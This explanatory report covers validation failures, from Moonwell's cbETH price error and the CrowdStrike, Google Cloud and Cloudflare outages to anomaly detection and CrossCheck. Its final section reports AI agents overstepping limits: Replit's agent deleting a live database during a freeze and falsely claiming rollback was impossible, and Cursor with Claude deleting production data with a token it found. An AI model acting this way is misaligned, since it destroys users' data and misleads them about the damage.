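Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the error after four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. This stopped the second group but not the liquidations. Correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and nobody could bypass them. Bots took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million. The protocol was left with $1.78 million of bad debt, more than half of it in borrowed cbETH.

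Moonwell later put the net losses of 181 borrowers at $2.68 million, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026). The calculation values each seized token at $2,200 and subtracts the debt that the bots repaid. At that price, losses this large require at least 1,218 tokens, so the count of 1,096 probably omits some later liquidations. The recovery plan, which needed a vote, offered about $310,000 immediately and the rest from future revenue over up to 12 months.

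A waiting period protects users against hasty or malicious changes, but here it also delayed the fix. An emergency switch that could only pause liquidations would have kept most of that protection. The faulty change presumably went through the same process as the fix. If so, anyone could have run it on a test copy days before it took effect and compared the new price with the old one.

### Claude's part

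Rekt lists Claude's contributions to the code. Claude tidied an import, handled a case in which two configurations share a price feed, and added a test that the price is above zero, which the faulty price of 1.12 passes. Rekt says elsewhere that the AI made the error, but the list doesn't include the missing multiplication, so it's unclear who wrote the faulty part. The problem went unnoticed in both the reviews and the vote. GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, human reviewers approved the change, and 99.1% of the votes were in favor.

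The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as an AI incident in *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026). According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened the criticism, accepting that even senior developers could have made the mistake but still faulting Moonwell for not testing enough. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy similarly said that automated tests catch such errors whoever writes the code, but that none of Moonwell's tests checked whether the price made sense.

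Moonwell's record supports the softer view. It had two other pricing failures in roughly the previous four months, and neither Rekt nor Protos mentions an AI model in connection with them.

| Date | What the feed reported | Bad debt in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | Three tokens below their prices on other markets, during a crash | 1.7 million |
| 4 November 2025 | One wrsETH, another token linked to ether, at about 1.65 million ETH | 3.7 million |
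| 15 February 2026 | One cbETH at 1.12 dollars | 1.78 million |

In November, an attacker began borrowing against the inflated token within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. The attacker took about $1 million, as Behnke (2025) reports in *Explained*. No human reviewer can respond within 30 seconds, so a check has to run before the protocol uses the price.

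### Measuring an unusual change

A fixed range for cbETH, say 500 to 10,000 dollars, would have blocked the price of 1.12, but someone would have to set such limits for every token and keep them current. Anomaly detection derives its limits from past values. One common version has five steps:

1. Divide the new value by the last accepted value and take the natural logarithm.
2. Find the median of the same figure over a past period, which gives the usual change.
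3. Find how far each past change lies from that median, and take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation.
4. Divide the new change's distance from the usual change by the usual distance.
5. Flag the value if the result exceeds a threshold.

With *x<sub>t</sub>* for the new value, *x<sub>t−1</sub>* for the last accepted one, and *m* for the median of past changes, the score is:

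$$r_t = \ln\frac{x_t}{x_{t-1}}, \qquad z_t = \frac{|r_t - m|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_i |r_i - m|}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when changes follow a normal distribution. The logarithm treats rises and falls alike, since doubling gives 0.69 and halving gives −0.69. It also turns a unit error into a fixed distance, so writing cents instead of euros always adds 4.61, whatever the product's price.

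At Moonwell, the natural logarithm of 1.12/2,200 is about −7.6. If the token's daily changes have a spread of 4%, the error is about 190 times that spread, so almost any threshold would catch it.

The median matters because past errors can hide new ones. For example, a price history might contain nine ordinary daily changes of −0.055, −0.039, −0.027, −0.012, 0, 0.014, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.058. It might also contain an earlier error the same size as Moonwell's and its correction, which add changes of −7.58 and 7.58. The table shows how the next such error would score.

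| History | Standard deviation | Score | Spread from medians | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary changes | 0.038 | 202 | 0.040 | 190 |
| With the old error and its correction | 3.39 | 2.2 | 0.058 | 131 |

A system that used the ordinary standard deviation and a threshold of 3 would accept the second error because the first had inflated the standard deviation. Medians barely move until errors make up a large part of the history.

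If a shop keeps a keyboard's price the same on most days, the median distance is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the software needs a minimum spread, such as 0.04. The spread must also match the time between values. If price changes are independent of one another, a daily spread of 4% corresponds to only about 0.24% over five minutes, so a limit set for daily prices is much too loose for a feed that updates every few minutes.

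With a spread of 0.04 and a threshold of 5, the check accepts anything from an 18% fall to a 22% rise. Applied to the shop's keyboard, which costs 49.90 euros, it gives these results:

| New price | Log ratio | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,990.00, in cents | 4.61 | 115 | Flagged |
| 24.95, a real half-price sale | −0.69 | 17 | Flagged |
| 41.93, tax missing | −0.17 | 4.4 | Passes |
| 47.90, another keyboard's price | −0.04 | 1.0 | Passes |

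No threshold separates the errors from the correct price, because the sale scores higher than two of the three errors. Lowering the threshold to 4 would catch the missing tax, but it would also flag every discount of 15% or more.

### What to do with a flagged value

A flagged value must not become the basis of the next comparison. If Moonwell's software had logged a warning but accepted 1.12, a second reading of 1.12 would have had a log ratio of zero and passed.

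The shop can keep yesterday's price while an employee reads the email, but if a lending protocol keeps the old price and the token really has collapsed, users can deposit nearly worthless tokens and borrow against their former value. Pausing borrowing and liquidations together stops anyone from profiting from a wrong price, but lenders have to wait while the collateral behind their loans may be losing value. A short pause seems the smaller risk when the reported change is 99.9%.

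A check that changes a suspicious value instead of holding it can cause the harm it should prevent. In March 2026, the lending protocol Aave had a cap on the exchange rate of the token wstETH, which its software calculated from a past value. The calculation was wrong, so the cap fell below the true rate and pushed a correct price down by 2.85%. Value The Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* reports that this led to the liquidation of 10,938 wstETH in 34 accounts. Aave incurred no bad debt, but liquidators made nearly 499 ETH. If the software had stopped after comparing the price with the cap, it would have produced a false alarm, which someone could have investigated before any loan was liquidated.

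### Comparing many values at once

Statistical offices have long faced the same problem with business surveys, in which thousands of firms report figures every month. The Hidiroglou-Berthelot method, which two statisticians at Statistics Canada published in 1986, compares each firm's change with the changes at other firms in the same period. Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be firm *i*'s new value divided by its old one, and *m* the median of these ratios across all firms. The method first makes rises and falls symmetrical:

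$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 - m/r_i & \text{if } r_i < m \\ r_i/m - 1 & \text{if } r_i \ge m \end{cases}$$

If the median ratio is 1, a firm whose value doubles gets 1 and a firm whose value halves gets −1. The method then gives more weight to large firms, using a number *U* between 0 and 1:

$$E_i = s_i \times \left[\max(x_{i,t-1},\, x_{i,t})\right]^U$$

Suppose the shop doubles the price of a keyboard from 50 to 100 euros and of a server from 5,000 to 10,000. With *U* at 0.5, the keyboard scores 10 and the server 100, so an employee looks at the server first. With *U* at 0, the size of the price doesn't affect the score. Finally, the method flags scores that lie too far outside the middle half of all scores, measured as a multiple of the distance from the median to the lower or upper quartile.

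Comparing values with one another reduces false alarms when they all change for the same reason. If a supplier raises all its prices by 30%, the median ratio becomes 1.3 and an ordinary product no longer stands out. But this method also misses an error that affects nearly every value. If the model writes nearly every price in cents, the median ratio is 100 and the method flags only the few correct prices. The shop therefore also has to compare the median ratio with past median ratios.

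### Auto-Validate-by-History

Writing such rules by hand for thousands of data columns takes a lot of work. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from Microsoft that generates them. The system works on data that arrives in regular batches, and it checks statistics of a whole column, such as the average, the number of rows or the share of empty fields, rather than single values. The paper's example of a unit error comes from Google, where a program that recorded the age of web pages switched from days to hours, so it recorded the age of a 30-day-old page as 720.

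For each statistic, the system calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* over past batches and considers limits at various distances *β* on either side of the mean. It bounds the false alarm rate with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

$$\text{false alarm rate} \le \left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2$$

Suppose that, on average, 90% of a column's fields have a value, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. By Chebyshev's inequality, limits of 85% and 95% produce false alarms in at most 4% of correct batches, and limits of 80% and 100% in at most 1%. Averages and counts tend towards a normal distribution, so the system uses a much tighter bound for them. At five standard deviations, this bound is less than one in a million, compared with 4% under Chebyshev's inequality.

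These bounds assume that the statistic keeps varying around the same level. Website traffic that grows every day breaks this assumption, so the system tests for trends. If it finds one, it checks the change from one batch to the next instead of the level. It can also compare each Monday with the previous Monday.

To choose among the many possible rules, the system damages a column in 60 ways, such as multiplying its values by 10, 100 or 1,000, or emptying half its fields. It repeatedly adds the rule that catches the most additional damage relative to the bound on its false-alarm rate, and stops when the bounds add up to a set limit, such as 0.1%. For numeric columns, it typically chose three rules, few enough for an engineer to read and approve.

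Tu and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production data, each over 60 batches. They measured false alarms with 60,000 tests on real batches, and detection with 40,000 tests in which they replaced the next batch with a similar column from elsewhere. The system combined few false alarms with many detections better than any other method in a comparison of more than 20. Google's and Amazon's validation tools raised few false alarms but missed many of the replacements. A fixed rule based on median absolute deviation also did worse, because it couldn't adapt to each column. The system's actual false alarm rate stayed below its target, and it detected all three past incidents that Microsoft's engineers supplied.

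The detection results apply to large errors, since replacing a whole column is a much bigger change than one wrong price. A second benchmark used artificial errors of the same ten types that the system practises on when choosing its rules, which probably favours it. Even so, it struggled most with numeric columns in which a few digits had changed or disappeared.

A check on the batch average can miss a single wrong price. If the shop updates 3,000 prices that average 50 euros, one price of 4,990 instead of 49.90 raises the average by about 3%, which could be normal variation. If the whole batch is in cents, the average rises a hundredfold. The shop therefore needs to check each product's price as well as the batch.

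### When the market really moves

Comparing a price with past values can't show whether a large change is an error or a real price movement. White describes a cryptocurrency crash in which prices swung violently and several tokens stopped matching the value of the assets they were supposed to track. A strict comparison with the previous day's prices would have flagged many correct prices during that crash, when lenders most needed current ones.

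The usual remedy is a second, independent source. One would have been relevant to Moonwell's failure in October 2025, when prices on different markets drifted far apart. According to Fechuky's *Remediation of Bad Debt From 10/10 Using Reserves*, the attacker used a very short-term loan as collateral to borrow three tokens at the feed's low prices, then sold them on markets where prices were still higher. Prices were falling everywhere, so a fall in the feed looked normal, but a comparison with those other markets could have shown that it had fallen too far.

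Combining the two comparisons gives four cases:

| Change from the last value | Second source | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Agrees | Correct value | Accept |
| Large | Agrees | Real market move | Accept |
| Large | Disagrees | Error in one source | Hold |
| Small | Disagrees | Outdated value or slow drift | Hold |

When two sources disagree, the software can't tell from them alone which is wrong. With three, it can use the median, which stays close to the truth as long as two are right. But the sources have to be actually independent. If two feeds take their prices from the same exchange, a problem there produces the same wrong value in both, and the check in the table's second row accepts it. Similarly, the shop can confirm the half-price keyboard on the manufacturer's website, but having the model reread the same email wouldn't confirm it.

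### The book that cost 23.7 million dollars

A slow error can pass every check that compares a value with the previous day's. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let ordinary software set their prices for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out their rules by watching the page, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have a copy and charged more so that it could buy profnath's and still make a profit if someone ordered.

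Each rule makes sense alone. Together they multiply the price by a constant every day:

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

The price rose by about 27% a day and peaked at 23,698,655.93 dollars on 18 April. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reports that profnath then noticed the price. The next day, profnath's price was 106.23 dollars, and bordeebook's soon fell to 134.97 dollars. Under the same two rules, the price would climb from 134.97 dollars back to the peak in about 51 days.

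The table shows when three checks would first flag bordeebook's price, assuming the price had been steady at $134.97 for a month before the spiral began.

| Check | Limit | First flag |
|---|---|---|
| Change since the day before | 50% | Never |
| Change over 30 days | Doubling | Day 3 |
| Fixed ceiling | 1,000 dollars | Day 9 |

A daily limit of 20% would have caught the first step, but limits that adapt to recent data can stop catching the spiral. If the software uses the median change over the last nine days as the usual change, that median is a 27% rise after five days of 27% rises, and the next one scores zero. The adjustment that lets Tu and colleagues' system accept growing traffic has the same weakness, because a price that grows at a constant rate is regular.

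The 30-day comparison detects drift only if it is fast enough. A price that rises 2% a day is up 81% after 30 days, which never triggers the comparison, but it reaches the 1,000-dollar ceiling on day 102. A ceiling applies however the price got there. The ceiling was also easy to choose for this book, since used copies started at 35.54 dollars.

Prices can spiral downwards too. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, each undercutting the other by 0.17%, the price would have fallen by 0.34% a day and halved in about 204 days. No practical limit on daily price changes would flag such small steps, so an automatic pricing rule also needs a floor, such as what the seller paid for the book.

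## Configuration that validators accepted at CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare

Configuration, the files and records that tell software how to behave, is hard to judge apart from the program that reads it, because a setting that works in one version may crash the next. Between July 2024 and November 2025, CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare each distributed configuration that passed their own checks and then crashed the software that read it. None of the companies reports that an AI model wrote the configuration. Engineers wrote CrowdStrike's, an ordinary database query generated Cloudflare's, and Google's incident report doesn't specify whether a person or a program entered the faulty record.

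### A twenty-first input at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells a security program, the sensor, that runs on its customers' computers. It regularly sends the sensors content files that describe new patterns of suspicious behaviour. These files are data, but the sensor reads them inside the kernel, the core of Windows, where a memory error crashes the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, one such file crashed 8.5 million Windows devices. Sensors could receive it for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024).

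The file relied on a template that CrowdStrike had added in February to detect attacks on the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), three components had to agree on how many inputs the template used:

- A definitions file listed 21 inputs.
- The validator compared every new content file with the definitions file, so it also worked with 21.
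- The sensor's code supplied only 20 inputs to the interpreter, the part of the sensor that matches inputs against patterns.

The mismatch did no harm for five months because every pattern had a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st position, so the interpreter never read the missing input. One of two patterns released on 19 July had a non-wildcard criterion there. The validator accepted it, and the computer crashed when the interpreter tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20.

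The validator had checked the file correctly, but against definitions that didn't match the sensor. The engineers' editing tool used the same definitions file, so the engineers and the validator shared the same mistake, and their agreement was no evidence that the patterns matched the sensor. The keyboard shop would have the same problem if the model and the validator both relied on a document that specified cents while the web store used euros.

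CrowdStrike had also tested the template, but all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st position. A separate stress test used a pattern that matched any value, so the template passed that too. CrowdStrike then treated the template as tested and didn't run each later pattern through the interpreter before release.

Such a run would have been the easiest general check. An engineer could have loaded the new file into a real sensor on a test computer and waited for the first relevant event, which would have crashed it. Comparing the two numbers, 21 and 20, while building the sensor is even easier. CrowdStrike wrote that check on the day of the outage and found no other template with the wrong number of inputs. However, it catches only this kind of mismatch, whereas a test with the software that actually reads the file can reveal problems that nobody predicted.

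The test has to use the sensor versions that customers run and exercise the new part of the file. For every input, CrowdStrike now runs a test with a criterion other than a wildcard. It also added a check inside the interpreter to stop reads past the end of the list, so the sensor no longer depends on the validator being right.

### Blank fields at Google Cloud

Requests to Google Cloud's APIs pass through Service Control, which checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Every region runs its own copy, which reads policies from its own database. One policy change crashed every copy, according to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

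On 29 May 2025, Google added code for a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region, a standard precaution. The rollout caused no failures because the code ran only when a policy required it, and no region had such a policy yet. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, and the system copied it to every region within seconds. The new code then followed a null pointer and had no error handling for this case, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

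The gradual release had tested the code without the data, which was first tested in production when it reached every region at once.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had built a switch to turn off this part of the code, and they finished applying it 40 minutes after the outage began. The largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Google's status service was also down, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour.

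A required-field rule would have been the cheapest check here, but it's easy to write one that blank fields pass. In JSON Schema, the keyword "required" tests only whether a field is present. The shop would see these results for its currency field if it had no list of allowed currencies:

| Content of the field | "Required" alone | Required, text, at least one character |
|---|---|---|
| Field missing | Rejected | Rejected |
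| Null, meaning no value | Passes | Rejected |
| Empty text | Passes | Rejected |
| A single space | Passes | Passes |

Some fields may be legitimately blank in older policies. The rule would then have to require those fields only in policies that use the new quota check.

Google promised to make the software that reads the policies handle errors from missing fields, and to copy data to regions gradually, but it didn't list a required-field rule among its fixes. It will also have Service Control fail open, which means continuing to serve requests when one of its checks breaks. Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, since the worst result is that some customers briefly use too much, but it would be dangerous for an authorisation check.

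### A file that outgrew its limit at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and gives each request a score that estimates whether a bot sent it. The machine learning model that computes the scores needs a list of features, which are the request traits it uses. Ordinary software generates this list every five minutes and sends it to the whole network so that the model can keep up with attackers.

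On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the list. The query that built the list asked for a table's columns without specifying which database to look in. The change made a second database visible, so the query returned the same columns again (Cloudflare, 2025). Every row was well-formed and described a real feature, but many were duplicates.

The software that read the list had reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60. The faulty list had more than 200. Cloudflare says the query result more than doubled, but doubling would give only about 120 features, and Cloudflare doesn't explain the rest of the increase.

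Unlike the validator at CrowdStrike, the check against the limit of 200 detected the bad file. But the surrounding code did not handle the error that the check returned, so the program stopped serving traffic. An older version of the software did not crash on the file but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors.

An automated test detected a problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline, but engineers took about three hours to find the cause. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad lists alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. This looked like an attack, particularly as Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. Engineers stopped distributing the lists at 14:24 and restored most traffic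 at 14:30 with an older list.

Comparing the number of features with the number in the previous list would have stopped the file before it left the database. The list normally stayed the same size, so even a rule that rejected changes of more than 20% would rarely have raised a false alarm. The rule would also have rejected a list of 120 features, which the limit of 200 allows. As with prices, the comparison must use the last accepted value.

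A test for repeated feature names would also have worked. It needs no history and catches a single duplicate, which the size comparison would miss. The size comparison catches more kinds of error, such as a query that returns half the features.

If a new list fails either test, the software can keep using the previous one, which is only five minutes old. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that its systems now keep the old configuration when they can't read the new one, and let traffic through if there is no old one. That would prevent a repeat of the crash, but the software might still load a list with 120 features, half of them duplicates, because such a list is readable.

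### Staged rollout as a check by effect

Staged rollout checks a value by its effect, so it can catch errors that nobody thought of in advance, which the simple checks above can't. An operator sends a change to a small share of machines, waits, and measures whether they still work before sending it to more. If crashes or errors increase, the operator restores the previous version.

CrowdStrike now sends new content to a small test group first and then to progressively larger groups, waiting after each. If it had started with 1% of the 8.5 million devices, the first stage would have crashed about 85,000. Cloudflare already released software this way, starting with its employees and free customers, but not configuration. It has since built Snapstone, which releases configuration the same way and automatically reverses a change if the measurements get worse. Cloudflare expects the faulty feature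 list would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

Releasing a change in stages delays it for later customers. With four stages 30 minutes apart, the last customers get the change 90 minutes after the first. If the change is to a list that software regenerates every five minutes, those customers would always be using a version that is 90 minutes old, and about 18 versions would be moving through the stages at once.

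Security companies have a particular reason to dislike such delays. On 5 December 2025, while hurrying to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare made a change that reached its whole network in seconds. It cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Even so, Cloudflare (2026) concluded that it rarely needs to deploy changes that fast.

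How long each stage should last depends on how often the fault appears. If it strikes each machine once every *T* hours on average, independently of the others, then the chance of seeing it at least once on *n* machines in *w* hours is:

$$P = 1 - e^{-nw/T}$$

A fault that occurs on a machine once every 1,000 hours on average has a 5% chance of appearing within half an hour on 100 machines, and an over 99% chance on 10,000. But a larger group doesn't help when no machine meets the condition that triggers the fault, as with Google's new code before the first policy that used it. Waiting longer may not help either. Microsoft's Outlook and Teams failed around the world on 12 November 2026 because of a bug in a software change that had begun rolling out in July. The change ran worldwide for more than three months before heavier traffic and reduced server capacity exposed the bug, according to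 Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*.

Staged rollout also detects only effects that somebody measures. A count of error pages would have caught the faulty list on Cloudflare's newer software, but the older version produced no error pages, only bot scores of zero. Likewise, nothing crashes if the model leaves out the tax and the shop shows the keyboard at 41.93 euros to 1% of visitors. Sales may even rise, and the shop could take that as a reason to continue the rollout.

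### An empty value that meant everything

Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, in which the software didn't crash. Some customers bring their own ranges of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces them to other networks so that traffic can reach those addresses. Removing a prefix at a customer's request was manual work, and engineers had written a program to automate it.

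The program queried an internal service for the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it passed the "pending_delete" filter without a value. The service treated the empty value as no filter and returned every prefix. Every entry in the response was a real prefix in the right format, and the program began deleting them.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the program had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes by the time an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Only about a quarter were withdrawn because the program worked through the list gradually. Cloudflare still had to restore those prefixes, and for about 300 of them, engineers also had to put back settings that the program had removed from machines around the world. Going back to an earlier version works much less well after an instruction to delete something than after one file replaces another,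 where it works well.

The engineers had tested the steps a customer would take, but not a program acting without a customer's request. Their test data also wasn't realistic enough to expose the error. The faulty program was part of Cloudflare's effort to make changes safer after the two outages in 2025.

A schema that allowed only true or false for the filter would have rejected the empty value, and Cloudflare plans to define such values more strictly. It also plans to halt changes that happen too fast or affect too much at once. The program withdrew about 22 prefixes a minute, so a limit of 50 an hour would have stopped it in under three minutes. The same limit would also stop mistaken withdrawals with other causes, such as a customer request that names the wrong prefixes, if there were enough of them to exceed it.

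### CrossCheck: comparing configuration with the network

None of these rules can detect a false value if the field is filled in and the value's size is plausible. To detect one, a validator needs evidence from outside the record. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a validator for wide-area networks, which connect a company's data centres across continents. A central program called a controller chooses the network's routes using two inputs: the demand, which is the amount of traffic from each entry point to each exit, and the topology, which is a map of the working links and their capacities.

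Krentsel and colleagues, from Berkeley, Google and the Technion, studied all major outages in one large cloud provider's network from 2019 to 2024. Wrong inputs to the controller caused more than a third of them. In one case, the software that assembled the controller's map of the network didn't wait for all routers to reply, so the map was missing about a third of the available capacity. The map still passed the operator's checks, which required that neither the map nor any region in it be empty. The controller then calculated the best possible routes for the incomplete map, which caused congestion on the real network.

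A stricter rule could reject a correct map after a disaster that disables many routers. Price limits have the same problem in a market crash.

CrossCheck instead relies on the fact that a network measures the same traffic in many places. What one router sends over a link should arrive at the other end, and the traffic entering a router should equal the traffic leaving it. Combining the demand with the routers' forwarding tables also gives the load that each link should carry. For a link, and for a router with several links, this means:

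$$\ell_{\text{demand}} \approx \ell_{\text{sent}} \approx \ell_{\text{received}}, \qquad \sum \text{traffic in} \approx \sum \text{traffic out}$$

The equations hold only approximately because packets get lost, clocks differ and routes change during measurement. The routers' own counters can also be wrong. CrossCheck therefore first estimates the true load on each link by a vote. Suppose a link carries 80 units of traffic, and the counters at both ends have failed and show zero:

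| Estimate of the load | Value |
|---|---|
| Counter at the sending router | 0 |
| Counter at the receiving router | 0 |
| Load expected from the demand | 81 |
| Remainder at the sending router (200 in, 120 out on other links) | 80 |
| Remainder at the receiving router | 79 |

CrossCheck groups values that are within 5% of one another and picks the group with the most support, here about 80. The remainders depend on the counters of neighbouring links, which may also be wrong, so CrossCheck calculates them 20 times with different combinations. It then finalizes the estimate it is most confident about and repeats the process for the remaining links.

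CrossCheck then compares the estimates with the demand. If the counters work but the demand input is twice the true figure, the expected load is 160 and the other four estimates are about 80, so CrossCheck accepts 80. A mismatch on one link might be noise. But a wrong demand figure affects every link on the traffic's route, whereas a faulty router mostly affects the links next to it. CrossCheck therefore raises an alarm only if too few links in the whole network have loads that match the demand.

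CrossCheck sets its two thresholds during a period when operators know the inputs are good. In this network, three-quarters of the links agreed to within 5.6%, so 5.6% became the permitted difference. The lowest share of agreeing links in two weeks determined the cutoff, 71.4%. For the map, CrossCheck takes a majority vote among five signals per link: the physical status at each end, the result of regular contact messages at each end, and whether any traffic is flowing.

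### What CrossCheck caught

Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck for four weeks alongside a production network with around 100 routers. It checked live data, but its verdicts didn't affect the controller. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known error, a bug that doubled every demand figure in a copy of the database. Existing checks had missed the bug, and people took most of three days to find it. The copy affected some planning systems but didn't feed the controller. A network-wide doubling is easy for this method to detect, so the live result is weak evidence of how well it detects small errors.

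The evidence on small errors comes from simulations with recorded traffic from the same network. When Krentsel and colleagues removed 2 to 3% of the total demand, CrossCheck detected the error 74% of the time, and it detected every removal of 5% or more. It did almost as well when they raised some figures and lowered others, which a simple check of the sum would miss because the total stays roughly the same. Errors were harder to detect in small networks, because errors in opposite directions more often cancel out on a shared link.

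The repair step matters most for preventing false alarms. In a test on a smaller research network with 30% of the counters faulty, CrossCheck rejected correct demand more than 90% of the time without repair and less than 2% of the time with it. On the large network, it raised no false alarms until more than 30% of the counters showed zero. Missing forwarding tables are a greater weakness, since false alarms began when just over 4% of routers failed to report theirs.

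A low false alarm rate is essential here because controllers recalculate routes every few minutes. With a check every five minutes, a rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms a day. Krentsel and colleagues prove that the rate falls exponentially with the number of links *n*. If *p* is the share of links that agree when the demand is correct and *Γ* is the cutoff, then:

$$\text{false alarm rate} \le e^{-nD}, \qquad D = \Gamma \ln\frac{\Gamma}{p} + (1-\Gamma)\ln\frac{1-\Gamma}{1-p}$$

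With *p* at 75% and *Γ* at 71.4%, the formula gives these upper limits:

| Links | Highest possible false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% |
| 5,000 | Less than one in ten million |

The proof assumes that links vary independently, but a route change disturbs several at once, so the real rate could be higher. Four weeks without a false alarm is also a short record. The cutoff is just below the lowest score from two weeks. If scores keep varying in the same way, there is only a one-in-three chance that no score in the next four weeks will be lower than that. The lack of false alarms may therefore be partly due to the small margin or to luck, and an operator would probably have to adjust the cutoff over time.

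Each run takes about ten seconds, most of it spent on the repair step. The controller could calculate new routes in the meantime and wait for the result before applying them, so the check would add little delay, unlike a staged rollout.

Krentsel and colleagues expect the approach to work for other control systems, such as those for power or building climate. It needs a quantity that several instruments measure independently and whose measurements have to add up. The shop's stock is such a quantity, because yesterday's count plus deliveries minus sales should equal today's count, and a wrong number in any of those records would upset the balance. There is no such balance for the shop's prices, and listing a keyboard at 47.90 euros instead of 49.90 leaves every stock count correct.

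## Infrastructure changes made by AI agents

AI agents now write configuration and run the commands that apply it. An agent with the right credentials can delete a database with one well-formed command, which the cloud provider's software executes as it would an engineer's.

### Deletions at Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an agent from Replit, a platform that writes programs from descriptions. According to the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days having it build a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code. During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

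The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions Lemkin's order not to change code without permission. That order and the freeze were both instructions to the model. To stop the deletion, a check would have needed a record that a freeze was in force and that this database was the live one. Ordinary software could then have refused every change until Lemkin lifted the freeze.

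The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. An agent's reports of damage therefore need checking as much as its commands.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's host, Railway. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that someone had created for managing web domains, bubbles.town reports. The central part of the command, as printed by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your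 database. Guardrails fix that*, was short:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The identifier was valid and the volume existed, but it held production data. A check would have needed the volume's environment, which Railway could look up, and the fact that the task concerned only staging, which only PocketOS knew. With a token limited to staging, Railway's software would have had both. Railway offers such tokens, but the one used here covered the whole account.

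In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, blamed both the coding agent and Railway's API, and accused AI companies of advertising safety before they deliver it. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, replied that the API had carried out an authenticated request as it always did, but conceded that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious.

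Before the PocketOS incident, Railway let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it in the dashboard, but deletions through the API were immediate. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before the incident, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that the documentation described API deletions as permanent. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API, which it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, Railway had recovered PocketOS's data by 27 April. The delay works without any knowledge of the task, as long as somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours.

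The third case involves Terraform, which builds cloud systems from configuration files and records what it manages in a state file. In February 2026, an agent migrating infrastructure for DataTalks.Club ran "terraform destroy" with an outdated state file, deleting the production database and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from an internal snapshot held by Amazon's support staff, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026). To catch the error, a check would have needed information showing that the resources in the old file were still in use.

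That paper points out that instructions failed to stop the agent in all three cases, and that something the agent could not reach saved the data. An agent can also lose its instructions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called OpenClaw that purged the emails of a safety director at Meta. The director said the agent had lost the instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history.

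### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

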